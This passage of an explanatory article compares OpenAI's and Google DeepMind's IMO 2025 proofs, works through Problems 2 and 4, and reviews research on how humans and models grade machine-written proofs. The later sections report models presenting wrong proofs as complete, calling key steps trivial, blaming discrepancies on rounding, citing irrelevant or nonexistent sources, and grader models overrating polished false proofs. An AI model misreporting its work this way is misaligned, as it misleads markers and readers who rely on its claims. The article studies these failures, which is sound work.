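
Problem 2 is plane geometry. Two circles with centres M and N cross at A and B, and the circle centred at M is smaller. The line MN meets the smaller circle at C and the larger at D, with C, M, N and D in that order. P is the centre of the circle through A, C and D. The line AP meets the smaller circle again at E and the larger again at F. H is the point where the altitudes of triangle PMN meet. The task is to prove that the line through H parallel to AP is tangent to the circle through B, E and F.

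OpenAI's model turned the whole problem into algebra. Marcus and Davis counted more than 300 lines of algebraic manipulation, excluding blank lines. This reflects the model's method more than its English, and the method is a respectable one that human contestants also use. The solver gives every point coordinates, turns every condition into an equation, and then calculates.

The first steps are easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose the circles centred at M and N have radii 13 and 15, and their centres are 14 apart. If M is the origin and the x-axis runs along MN, then N = (14, 0), C = (−13, 0) and D = (29, 0).

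Point A = (x, y) is 13 from M and 15 from N, which gives x² + y² = 169 and (x − 14)² + y² = 225. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 196 − 28x = 56, so A = (5, 12). B is the mirror image of A in the x-axis, so B = (5, −12).

P is equally far from C and D, so it lies above or below their midpoint and its first coordinate is 8. It is also equally far from A and C, and solving the resulting equation gives P = (8, −12).

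The altitude of triangle PMN from P is perpendicular to the x-axis, so H also has x-coordinate 8. The altitude from M is perpendicular to NP, which gives a linear equation for the y-coordinate of H. Solving it gives H = (8, −4).

The calculation then finds E and F by substituting the equation of line AP into the equations of the two circles. Each substitution gives a quadratic equation, but A is already one solution, so the other can be found without a square root. The circle through B, E and F has centre (7, −12.25) and radius √65/4. The line through H parallel to AP is 8x + y = 60, and its distance from that centre is also √65/4, so the line is tangent to the circle.

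With these numbers the calculation fits on a page. But a proof has to cover every pair of crossing circles, so the radii 13 and 15 become r and R, and the distance 14 between the centres becomes d. The 5 in A = (5, 12) is then (d² + r² − R²)/(2d). The other coordinates involve this fraction or the square root that goes with it, and the expressions grow with every new point, so a page of arithmetic can become hundreds of lines.

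A patient reader can check such a proof, since each line follows from earlier ones by rules taught in school, but can't see the geometry in it. In the example, the line MH has slope −4/8 and the line AD has slope −12/24, so they are parallel. They would be parallel whatever the numbers. N is equally far from A and D because both lie on the larger circle, and P is equally far from them by definition, so NP is perpendicular to AD. MH is an altitude, so it is also perpendicular to NP and therefore parallel to AD. By the same reasoning, NH is parallel to AC.

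Those few sentences explain where H is, and a reader can use the trick on other problems about circles. In coordinates, the same fact is an equality between two fractions that holds only after a substitution. Someone could verify every line of the calculation without noticing this fact, and rewriting the 300 lines in perfect English would not reveal it.

The contrast with human solutions is probably smaller than the line count suggests, because a line of algebra may hold only one short equation. Epoch AI also calls the problem a "total grind" for people, although the laborious steps in a human solution in the style of Euclid are at least about angles and circles.

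### Explanations for the style

OpenAI described the model's training only in general terms. Wei explained only the basic idea of reinforcement learning to Scientific American. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" beyond continued training of the company's general models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Readers therefore had to infer the reasons for the unusual English from the proofs, and they proposed several explanations.

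Many, including Epoch AI, thought the proofs looked like the working text in a chain of thought. The best support for this comes from Brown, who told Sequoia Capital that in its working text the model writes "good" a lot when it is confident and adds question marks when it is unsure. Hsu recalled "Seems hard" and "No progress" from the attempts at Problem 6. Marcus and Davis found similar remarks in the finished proofs.

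The resemblance is only limited evidence that the style came from the chain of thought. OpenAI published the proofs without the working text, so outsiders cannot compare the two. Some readers instead compared the proofs with chains of thought from other OpenAI models. Some of those are just as clipped, but an example OpenAI released in 2024 has complete sentences. o3, an earlier OpenAI model with similar training, gives its final answers in ordinary prose, whatever its working text looks like. So even if the style began in the chain of thought, something else has to explain why it reached the final answer.

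The team's own remarks directly support two of the proposed explanations, that nobody tuned the style of a research prototype and that nobody cleaned up the text at the end. In the Sequoia interview, Wei called the style "a little atrocious". He said that the very small team had not optimised for human readability as hard as it might have, though OpenAI already knew how to do so from ChatGPT. Brown added that the team had considered running the proofs through ChatGPT to make them more readable, but posted the originals for transparency.

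Neither of them explains the clipped sentences. Language models learn from published text, including textbooks and articles written in complete sentences. A model not tuned for style should tend to imitate that text, so some later stage of training probably led OpenAI's model to write in the style of notes.

One possible explanation is a pressure to be brief. A model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. Each token takes computation, and the model can handle only a limited number at once. If training favours correct answers that use fewer tokens, articles and verbs are easy to drop. A commenter in the coordinator's thread reported this as one of the explanations people were giving. It fits the individual sentences well but not the proofs as a whole, because a model under strong pressure to be brief should not keep returning to the same points on Problem 4, or state a fact about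 r and n that it never uses.

A weaker version of the idea is possible. The pressure may have applied to the working text, because a model that works for hours could run out of room, and the habit may have carried over to the final proof. Brown confirmed that the system ran many lines of work in parallel, with what he called a multi-agent component. If its parts exchanged drafts, their length would matter too. He declined to give details, so this is conjecture.

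The style may also reflect how the proofs were graded during training. Hsu told Scientific American that the project depended on being able to grade outputs that are not single answers. If the grading rewarded correct and complete steps and ignored prose, training would not have discouraged the model from dropping words like "the", and it may have encouraged the model to write out its checks. A note such as "(r odd)" could help a grader confirm a step even if it doesn't make the proof more pleasant to read. This would explain the mixture of clipped sentences and repetitive argument better than brevity does. But OpenAI has not said what the grader rewarded, and nobody outside the company can test the idea.

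The coordinator's thread also includes the opposite suggestion, that the model had been "RLHFed to death". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's ratings of its answers. The suggestion seems unlikely, because such ratings usually make a model's prose smoother, and Wei mentioned ChatGPT as an example of readable output that this model had not yet matched.

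Tworek said that all the solutions relied on natural-language proofs, although a few readers took the sparse style as a sign that the system used a formal language such as Lean somewhere. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team chose natural language over Lean because it wanted general methods. These claims come only from OpenAI, but nothing in the Problem 3 passage contradicts them. The passage's arrows and labels are ordinary mathematical shorthand, not Lean code.

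Marcus and Davis argued that the scratchy style is so untypical of language models that OpenAI's system could not simply be a standard one, and that this casts doubt on the claim that its methods would carry over to other fields. Epoch suspected that the style meant little, and the later interviews support Epoch's view. A standard chatbot's smooth prose comes partly from tuning that this model had not fully received, so the scratchy style is weak evidence about how the model reasons. Marcus and Davis also asked OpenAI whether its new techniques had caused the "stylistic weirdness". That was a more reasonable point to raise, and Wei's answer about readability does not settle it.

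## How do Gemini's 2025 solutions differ, and what did the graders say about them?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) is a 13-page document with solutions to the same five problems, and most of it reads like a textbook. Each solution opens with the official wording of the problem, introduces notation, and works through numbered steps or cases. The solutions usually state and prove their main claims as lemmas. Each is two or three pages long, so even the longest is shorter than some of OpenAI's.

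### Lemmas, steps and cases

In Problem 1, about sunny lines covering a triangle of points, Gemini coins the word "shady" for lines parallel to one of the triangle's sides. It gives the answer first and then proves a "Structural Lemma" about where the shady lines must be. Suppose n is 5 and exactly one of the five lines is vertical. The first column of the triangle contains five points, and the other four lines can each cover at most one of them, so the vertical line must run along that column. Similar arguments fix the positions of all the shady lines.

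Gemini then removes all the shady lines at once. If the five lines include one in each shady direction, the points left for the two sunny lines to cover are (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2). Two sunny lines can't cover all three, because a line through any two of these points is shady. A "Reduction Theorem" shows that, in general, the k sunny lines always have to cover a smaller triangle with k points on each side.

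This is the algebra that Epoch AI contrasted with Chen's one sentence. On Chen's difficulty scale, which Epoch uses, Problem 1 scores 5 and the next easiest problems score 15, so both models wrote laborious solutions to the problem that people find easiest. But the lemma is simpler than the algebra that proves it, and a reader can test it on a triangle with five rows before deciding whether to read the proof.

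On Problem 3, OpenAI's model introduced the step about powers of 2 with a clipped instruction, while Gemini wrote "First, we show f(n) is a power of 2 for all n." The argument that follows is the same in both, and both include the unneeded fact that the odd prime q divides n. But Gemini uses this fact in the last step, writing that "q | n implies q | qⁿ", although q divides qⁿ for any n. The full sentence makes the fact look necessary, so a careful reader may spend longer on it in Gemini's version.

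OpenAI's passage also has a numbered heading, "Structure in non-identity case", and marks its conclusion with two asterisks for later reference. Both systems use headings and labels, but Gemini's are more informative. For example, "Lemma 2 (Classification)" comes with a complete statement that a reader can understand without looking back.

That lemma is also easier for a beginner than the corresponding step in Chen's solution. Gemini shows that if the set of primes p with f(p) greater than 1 is finite, every prime outside it leaves remainder 1 on division by the product of the primes in it. The set cannot be {2, 3}, for example, because 5 is outside it and leaves remainder 5 on division by 6. Considering the number that is one less than the product rules out every finite set except {2} and the empty set. Chen instead picks a large prime with a suitable remainder, which exists by Dirichlet's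 theorem, a result from university number theory. Gemini also proves its own version of the fact about powers of 2 dividing 5ⁿ − 1, which Chen treats as well known.

Gemini's solution to Problem 5 is more laboured. Alice picks a number on each odd turn and must keep the sum of all the numbers so far to at most λ times the turn number. Bazza picks a number on each even turn and must keep the sum of the squares to at most the turn number. A player who cannot move loses, and Alice can force a win if λ is greater than 1/√2. In both Gemini's and Chen's solutions, she plays 0 until a late turn and then plays a large number.

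In Chen's version, Alice waits until her one large number is big enough to break Bazza's limit by itself, which takes only a few lines to prove. If λ is 0.75, this happens on turn 513. In Gemini's "A-Spike-K" strategy, she plays the large number on turn 17, when it breaks the limit only in combination with Bazza's earlier numbers. Gemini therefore has to prove that Bazza could not have prevented this by choosing those numbers differently, which takes about half a page of algebra. A solution only has to establish who can win, so the faster win gains nothing.

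### The geometry problem

Marcus and Davis contrasted OpenAI's 300 lines of algebra on Problem 2 with Gemini's "Euclid-style answer". That description is only partly right, because Gemini's proof starts with angles but then uses vectors, cosines and, at one point, coordinates. The important difference is that a reader can see the plan of Gemini's proof.

The task is to prove that the line through H parallel to AP is tangent to the circle through B, E and F. Gemini identifies the point of tangency as V, the fourth corner of the parallelogram AMVN, and shows that V lies on the circle and is equally far from E and F. The tangent at V is therefore parallel to EF, which is the same line as AP. The remaining step is to show that VH is also parallel to AP.

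In the earlier numerical example, V is (9, −12), which lies on both the line through H and the circle. A coordinate proof can compare the centre's distance from the line with the radius, without finding V. Gemini's proof shows where the line touches the circle and why the line has the right direction.

Some steps are less enlightening. Gemini uses dot products and cosines to show that V's distance from both E and F is the difference between the two radii, which is 2 in the example. Chen's solution contains a simple reason for this. He calls the same point T and shows that it lies on the line ME. The parallelogram's side MV is as long as AN, which is 15, and E lies on that side at distance 13 from M, so the distance from E to V is 2. A reader could check every step of Gemini's calculation without noticing that M, E and V are on one line.

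Gemini also uses a paragraph of coordinates to prove that B and V lie on opposite sides of AP. Chen needs a similar paragraph near the end of his proof, so some of this work is due to the problem itself.

To show that VH is parallel to AP, Gemini cites "Sylvester's theorem" for a relation between the point where a triangle's altitudes meet and the centre of its circumscribed circle. The relation is correct, but readers can't trust a model's references without checking them. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the public version of Deep Think, a variation of the IMO model, cited several sources that did not exist or did not contain the stated results.

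### Problem 4 step by step

Problem 4 asks for every possible first term of an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers, each with at least three proper divisors (divisors smaller than the number itself). Each term after the first is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term. For example, the three largest proper divisors of 72 are 36, 24 and 18, so the next term is 78. Those of 78 are 39, 26 and 13, which add up to 78, so every later term is also 78.

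| First term | Following terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 78, 78, … | constant from the second term |
| 864 | 936, 1014, 1014, … | constant from the third term |
| 30 | 31 | breaks off, since 31 is prime |
| 374 | 243, 117, 61 | breaks off, since 61 is prime |

The possible first terms are the numbers 6 · 12ᴷ · J, where K is a whole number that is 0 or more and J is a positive whole number divisible by neither 2 nor 5. For example, 72 has K = 1 and J = 1, and 864 has K = 2 and J = 1.

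The main idea is to look at a term's smallest divisors instead of its largest. The three largest proper divisors of 72 are 72/2, 72/3 and 72/4, so the next term is 72 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or 72 × 13/12. The two smallest divisors above 1 of any multiple of 6 are 2 and 3, so only the third can vary. If such a term is divisible by 4, the next term is 13/12 times as large. If it is divisible by 5 but not by 4, the factor is 31/30. Otherwise the next term is the same.

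Google DeepMind's document divides the argument into five titled steps. Step 1 proves that every term is even. An odd term's three smallest divisors above 1 are at least 3, 5 and 7, so the next term is at most 71/105 as large and is also odd. After an odd term, the sequence would therefore decrease forever, which is impossible for positive whole numbers.

Step 2 proves that every term is a multiple of 3. An even number that is not a multiple of 3 also leads to a smaller number, but the decrease could stop if a later term were a multiple of 3. For example, 374 leads to 187 + 34 + 22 = 243, which is a multiple of 3. But 243 is odd, and Step 1 has already excluded odd terms. Gemini proves a lemma that if an even number is not a multiple of 3 but the next term is, the next term must be odd.

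In Step 3, Gemini sorts the multiples of 6 into "Regime A (Growth)", "Regime B (Boost)" and "Regime C (Fixed Point)", where each term is multiplied by 13/12, 31/30 and 1 respectively to give the next. In Step 4, it rules out Regime B because a term there would lead to an odd number, as 30 leads to 31. Regime A cannot last forever because every step in it uses up two factors of 2, so the sequence must end up in Regime C. In Step 5, Gemini uses this to work out how many factors of 2 and 3 the first term must have.

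A reader can follow this plan from the titles alone. The names of the regimes also help, although a "boost" of 31/30 is smaller than a "growth" of 13/12. Step 5 is harder to read because it reuses the letters A and B for the exponents of 2 and 3 in the first term while still discussing regime A. It is also harder to follow because Gemini gives the answer only in the last sentence of the solution, whereas it gave the answers to Problems 1 and 3 at the start, so a reader of Step 5 does not yet know what the exponents are for.

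Chen gives the possible first terms at the start and checks in a few lines that they work. His proof that there are no others has the same main steps as Gemini's but a much shorter ending. Once the sequence is constant, its value is a multiple of 6 that is divisible by neither 4 nor 5. Before that, each term is 12/13 of the next, as in 864, 936, 1014. The form of the first term follows immediately, whereas Gemini's proof takes about half a page of work with exponents to reach it.

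Gemini also distinguishes more cases than it needs. In Steps 1 and 2, it treats numbers with exactly three proper divisors separately, although the rule about small divisors applies to them too if the number itself is used as the third divisor. For example, the proper divisors of 27 are 1, 3 and 9, and their sum is 27/3 + 27/9 + 27/27. Gemini uses this trick only in Step 3, for the number 6. Chen's single inequality covers all numbers with exactly three proper divisors.

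Epoch AI found that both AI solutions took the same route. Marcus and Davis printed the openings of the two solutions together to show the contrast in style, and judged OpenAI's solution considerably longer and less well structured. Since both followed the same plan, the extra length probably comes from how OpenAI's model explained each case, not from a harder argument.

### How readers compared the two sets

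Marcus and Davis concluded that OpenAI's answers to Problems 1, 2 and 4 were correct but "significantly worse" than Gemini's. They thought OpenAI's system would not explain mathematics very effectively, but they did not want it to lose marks for its informal style, because human contestants also hand in imperfectly written solutions.

Davis is qualified to judge the solutions, as he placed sixth in the USA Mathematical Olympiad as a student. But he and Marcus knew which system had written each solution, and they did not set out criteria for a good one. Their praise for Gemini is also too generous in places. They wrote that its proofs could go into a journal article or a textbook with little or no editing, and that the worst one could say of them was that they were sometimes verbose. In Problem 4, an editor would also have to fix two fragments punctuated as sentences, "If aₙ were odd for some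 n." and "If 4|N." The proof of the lemma about factors of 3 is one long, dense paragraph, and its several cases would be easier to follow as a list.

Epoch AI's table gives one verdict per problem for both systems, and Epoch did not rank the two sets of solutions. On Problem 2, where Marcus and Davis saw the greatest difference, the verdict is "Grinded through it." Epoch wanted to know whether the models showed any new ability, and for that purpose the difference between 300 lines of algebra and a page of cosines mattered little. It was more impressed that both systems solved five problems without a logical gap when they could submit only one solution to each.

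The two readings are compatible, because two proofs can contain the same ideas and still differ greatly in how much the reader has to work out. The exception is Problem 2, where the systems used different methods and Gemini's argument is easier to understand for reasons that have little to do with its prose.

### The graders' statement

IMO coordinators marked Gemini's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. The announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who called the solutions "astonishing in many respects" and said the graders found them "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

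This is the only published comment on readability from the people who officially marked an AI system's solutions in 2025. It deserves some weight because the coordinators are experts who had read many student solutions to the same problems. But it is one sentence in Google's announcement, which also thanks Dolinar for his "support and endorsement". Google had good reason to print a favourable remark, and the announcement does not include the graders' notes.

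Dolinar described all five solutions as clear and precise but only "most" as easy to follow, which implies that the graders found at least one that was not. He did not say which. Problems 2 and 5 are plausible candidates because their solutions have the longest calculations. A solution that a coordinator finds easy to follow may still be hard for a student who is new to the problem.

The statement also can't show that Gemini's solutions were easier to follow than OpenAI's, because the IMO's graders never marked OpenAI's. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO confirmed only that Gemini's answers were complete and correct, and did not validate the system or process behind them.

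Five successful solutions are also a small and favourable sample of Gemini's writing. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, reports that human experts graded the same system on a wider range of olympiad-style problems, where it scored 89.0% on a basic set and 65.7% on an advanced one. These scores measure correctness, not style, but they mean that Gemini also wrote many proofs with gaps or errors, which the graders' praise for the five solutions does not cover.

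### What may explain Gemini's style

Luong and Lockhart report that Google gave Gemini access to "a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems", added general hints on approaching IMO problems to its instructions, and trained this version with reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. These choices may have influenced the writing.

A collection of good solutions would contain many stated lemmas, numbered cases and full sentences, which a language model readily imitates. The hints could also have helped if they covered presentation, but Google describes them only as advice on solving problems. The announcement doesn't make clear whether Gemini trained on the collection or could consult it while it worked.

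The corpus is probably not the whole explanation. Marcus and Davis point out that every earlier language model also wrote smooth proofs, including incorrect ones, and most of those models presumably had no such corpus. The corpus better explains features that ordinary chatbot prose often lacks, such as compact lemma statements and careful division into cases. Comparing the same model with and without the corpus could test this, but Luong and Lockhart do not report such a comparison.

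## Does a hard-to-read proof lose marks, and does a polished one hide errors?

Olympiad marking schemes give points for steps in an argument, not for prose, so awkward writing doesn't lose marks by itself. But a marker who can't follow a step may conclude that the writer hasn't proved it, and deduct marks. Good prose can lead a marker to accept a step that the writer hasn't proved, and language models now write good prose whether or not their mathematics is right.

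### What markers give points for

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme for a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) problem, which is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that is not a real number. The scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots.

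A solver who doesn't justify the reduction gets at most 6 of the 7 points. A solver loses 1 point for a small gap, such as not using the fact that two roots differ, and gets nothing for merely stating theorems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted this unofficial scheme from a human solution, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes it produced this way to be reasonable and of high quality.

The scheme has no criteria for style. The IMO's official outline lists clarity as a basis for the mark, but under a scheme like this, a marker can take unclear writing into account only where it leaves a step in doubt.

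Style makes more difference to the marker's workload. A former IMO team reserve, commenting under the IMO coordinator's forum post, pointed out that a clean answer along the expected lines is quick and easy to mark. If an answer is messy and unusual, the coordinators have to work out whether it is valid. If part of the proof is missing, they also have to judge consistently how big the gap is and how much credit the rest deserves.

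Coordinators normally settle such questions with the team leaders and with one another. The coordinator who wrote the post complained that representatives of AI companies instead walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. A conventional proof probably does better under those conditions, because a coordinator who is unsure about a terse step has nobody to consult.

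*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) set explicit rules on how much a proof has to explain. Human judges marked thousands of proofs by language models as correct or incorrect, and had to pass any proof that would earn at least 5 of 7 points. A proof loses about a point for skipping a step that follows "without much reasoning or manual work", so it can still pass. It fails if it calls a step trivial when the step isn't immediately obvious. It also fails if it leaves out heavy algebra, even if it outlines the method.

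The models were asked for "a proof, not a proof outline" and warned that the judge would assume they couldn't explain anything they left unexplained. Under these rules, a valid proof can fail because it is too terse. The judges could also abstain if they found a solution too complex or convoluted, so a very unreadable proof might get no verdict.

Markers don't always read so strictly. The former medallists whom OpenAI asked to mark its clipped proofs in 2025 passed all five.

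### Terse steps and gaps

Suppose a contestant has to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n, and writes only this:

> n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1). So 6 divides.

This step is terse. The contestant doesn't say why 6 divides the product, but the reason is short and any marker knows it: of three consecutive whole numbers, one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even.

Now suppose the task is to prove that n⁵ − n is a multiple of 30:

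> n⁵ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1). So 30 divides.

This answer has a gap because the contestant hasn't proved divisibility by 5, though it looks just like the other answer and its conclusion is also true. Three consecutive numbers guarantee only a factor of 6, and 30 also needs a factor of 5. For n = 7, none of the consecutive numbers 6, 7 and 8 is a multiple of 5, and the 5 comes from n² + 1, which is 50. In general, if n leaves remainder 2 or 3 on division by 5, then n² leaves remainder 4, so n² + 1 is a multiple of 5. For any other remainder, one of the three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 5.

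The contestant may have done this calculation in their head, or may have assumed that what worked for 6 would work for 30. A marker could probably tell from a fully written proof, because explaining the factors 2 and 3 but not 5 would leave an obvious gap. The clipped version omits all the reasons, so the marker can't infer anything from the missing argument for 5. The marker has to find that argument and then decide whether it was too much to leave out.

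In OpenAI's proof of Problem 3, a marker had to look back to an earlier result to find out that the step with the bracketed "(r odd)" was terse and not a gap.

### Good prose and bad mathematics

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad writing used to be a sign of bad mathematics, since a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasize the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says, because AI systems' answers look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

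Good writing never guaranteed a correct proof. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's last theorem to great applause in 1993, and then a reviewer found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to fix. But as Tao points out, a marker could once dismiss many hopeless proofs at a glance, and now has to read them.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) saw this early on in *Proof or Bluff?*. They gave eleven models four attempts at each of the six USAMO 2025 problems. Experienced olympiad contestants marked the solutions. The best model earned 30% of the points, and most earned less than 5%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluation platform, has since reported that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on USAMO 2026.

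The markers observed that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models almost always presented even their wrong solutions as complete. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution. o3-mini, another OpenAI model, often called a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it.

Putting the final answer in a box turned one right answer into a wrong one. On Problem 5, QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, found that all even numbers satisfy the condition but boxed only the number 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a model for a single boxed answer.

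The Open Proof Corpus shows the same overconfidence on a larger scale. Only 114 of its more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

Dekoninck and colleagues also describe errors that are easy to miss in fluent text. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 needed a lower bound on 3 − S/3, where S is a sum that is at least 3. This makes the expression at most 2, but R1 wrote that it was at least 2. The surrounding lines name the right theorem and correctly state when equality holds, so a reader checking whether the proof sounds competent would be reassured.

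Grok 3 Mini was asked to prove that three points lie on a circle for every acute-angled triangle. Its answer noted that this was true for equilateral triangles, cited calculations for specific triangles as confirmation, and attributed the discrepancies in those calculations to rounding errors. It then appealed to symmetry and stated the general result. The claim is true, but the answer doesn't prove it, and the explanation about rounding errors makes the work seem more careful than it is.

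In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO Shortlist, the list of candidates from which each year's problems are chosen. Many of the solutions had nothing to do with geometry, including one to a problem about contestants queuing outside a restaurant. The citations appeared where the model seemed to be stuck.

An invented or irrelevant citation is especially awkward for a marker, who has to find the source and read it. *QEDBENCH* (2026) collects comments from expert evaluators of university-level proofs. One expert says that a model found the right paper and gave a summary that "looks plausible at large" but did not explain the core idea. Another had not fully read the paper that a model was summarising, and judged the summary implausible from other evidence. So even an expert may rely on indirect signs when checking everything would take too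 long.

These selected examples show that fluent proofs can contain serious errors, but not that markers miss more errors in fluent proofs than in clumsy ones.

### How often human markers are wrong

The Open Proof Corpus gives the best idea of how well people read AI-generated proofs. Over four weeks, thirteen judges marked 5,062 proofs by six models and found 43% of them correct. All the judges had competed in the IMO or reached the final stage of their country's selection for it.

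A second judge marked about a tenth of the proofs, and the two verdicts agreed in 90.4% of cases. Other writers sometimes give this figure as the judges' accuracy, but it measures agreement. If each judge is wrong with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904.

This gives p ≈ 0.05, so each judge would be wrong about one time in twenty.

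The independence assumption is doubtful for the proofs Tao worries about. If a proof reads so well that both judges miss the error, they agree, and the calculation counts their shared mistake as a success, so the true error rate could be higher than 5%. Dekoninck and colleagues also found that most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, which suggests that judges wrongly accept proofs more often than they wrongly reject them.

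With a judge error rate of 5%, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends on how many proofs are correct to begin with. Suppose a judge misjudges 5% of correct proofs and 5% of incorrect ones, and reads 1,000 proofs, of which 430 are correct. The judge accepts about 409 correct proofs and 29 incorrect ones, so roughly one accepted proof in fifteen is wrong. On problems from the IMO Shortlist, the best model in the corpus was right only 18% of the time. With 180 correct proofs in 1,000, the judge would accept 171 correct proofs and 41 incorrect ones, so nearly one accepted proof in five would be wrong.

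A second reader would remove almost all of these errors if the two readers made mistakes independently, but helps less when persuasive writing causes the mistakes.

As models get better, a larger share of the judge's rejections are mistakes. If 980 of 1,000 proofs are correct, the same judge wrongly accepts only one proof but rejects 68, of which 49 are correct. A clipped style would then matter more, because the main risk is that the judge mistakes a terse step for a gap.

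Deciding whether a proof is correct is easier than giving it a mark out of 7. In ProofBench, Ma and colleagues' dataset of 435 machine-written proofs, experts who marked the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts had a marking scheme and had practised together.

### Model graders

Human marking is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. Early attempts went badly. When Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini a verified solution and a marking scheme, it awarded its own USAMO solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, compared with 0.9 from the human markers.

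The layout of the solutions may have affected the marks o3-mini gave. Human graders gave Grok 3 and the original DeepSeek-R1 the same average, 2.0 points, while o3-mini gave Grok 3 15.1 and DeepSeek-R1 19.3. Petrov and colleagues suspect that Grok 3's solutions scored lower because it tends to give several attempts at once or arrange them chaotically. They did not test this by rearranging the solutions.

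Later models agree much better with people. The table gives the share of proofs on which each marker's verdict matched a human one:

| Marker | Test | Agreement with a human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Second human judge | Open Proof Corpus | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | Open Proof Corpus | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Open Proof Corpus | 85.4% |
| Failing every proof | Open Proof Corpus | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | IMO-GradingBench | 85.5% |
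| Gemini 3.1 Pro | IMO-GradingBench | 84.0% |
| Failing every proof | IMO-GradingBench | 71.5% |

When *The Mathematician's Assistant* (Henkel, 2025) summarised the corpus for working mathematicians that summer, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model judge. GPT-5 later came close to the human figure, and reached 90.8% by majority vote over five judgments of each proof. But on undergraduate problems, GPT-5 fell to 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 70.9%. Most of the models that judged their own proofs were worse at judging those than other models' proofs.

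The IMO-GradingBench figures come from Grayzel's *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026). The benchmark contains 1,000 proofs with human marks, and Grayzel tested the two models in the table on 200 of them, with a correct solution for comparison. The results are lower than GPT-5's but not directly comparable, because Grayzel used different proofs and required 6 points for a pass instead of 5. Grayzel also could not afford to test GPT-5.5 Pro, so a stronger judge may already exist.

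Grayzel found that cheaper models judged proofs about as well as the expensive ones. The safest rule was to pass a proof only if three cheap models all passed it, but people had failed about one in seven of the proofs it passed. He concludes that model judges can approximate human marks but can't certify that a proof is correct.

Correlation can make model graders look more reliable than this, because a grader that gave every proof two points more than human experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, which introduced IMO-GradingBench, reports a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 between its automatic proof grader and human experts, but still calls human expertise the gold standard when the stakes are high.

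ProofGrader's mistakes come closest to direct evidence that polish misleads a marker. This grader, developed by Ma and colleagues, combines five gradings by o3, which is given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Its marks differ from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. Ma and colleagues examined 50 solutions it had misgraded. It gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated machinery, even when their central claims were false. About as often, it gave too little credit, for example by marking down correct proofs for omitting tiny justifications.

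Model graders overmarked proofs more when they had no reference solution or marking scheme. All six models that Ma and colleagues tested this way gave marks that were too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. o3 overmarked the worst proofs the most. This is a bad sign for anyone who wants a model to check a proof of a new result, because no reference solution exists.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders on deliberately deceptive proofs. They made 48 of these by planting subtle errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, in correct solutions to USAMO 2025, so that each deserved a particular lower mark. Most of the text still read like a good proof. Two human experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts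 agreed with each other.

The test is small, and it doesn't show how much the good prose contributed, because nobody marked the same errors in badly written proofs. The other datasets have the same limitation. Ma and colleagues say that ProofBench scores only correctness, and they leave readability, clarity and elegance to future work.

An experiment on style would need two versions of each proof, one clear and one terse, with the same steps and the same errors. Each marker would see only one version of a given proof. It would also help if the markers didn't know that a machine had written the proofs. The MathArena team has shown that this is possible. The official jury of the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer competition for undergraduates marked a set of AI-generated solutions without being told where they came from.

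## Have machine proofs become easier to read since 2025?

AI systems scored full marks at the 2026 olympiad, but almost nothing has been published on how readable their proofs are. Two 2026 studies of other problems offer better evidence. In one, the newest models from OpenAI and DeepSeek write with much less padding than their predecessors, while Google's newer models are wordier. In the other, models' proofs of Euclid's theorems are longer than those in the standard English translation and cite many more definitions. Neither study tested whether people find the newer proofs easier to follow.

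### The proofs from IMO 2026

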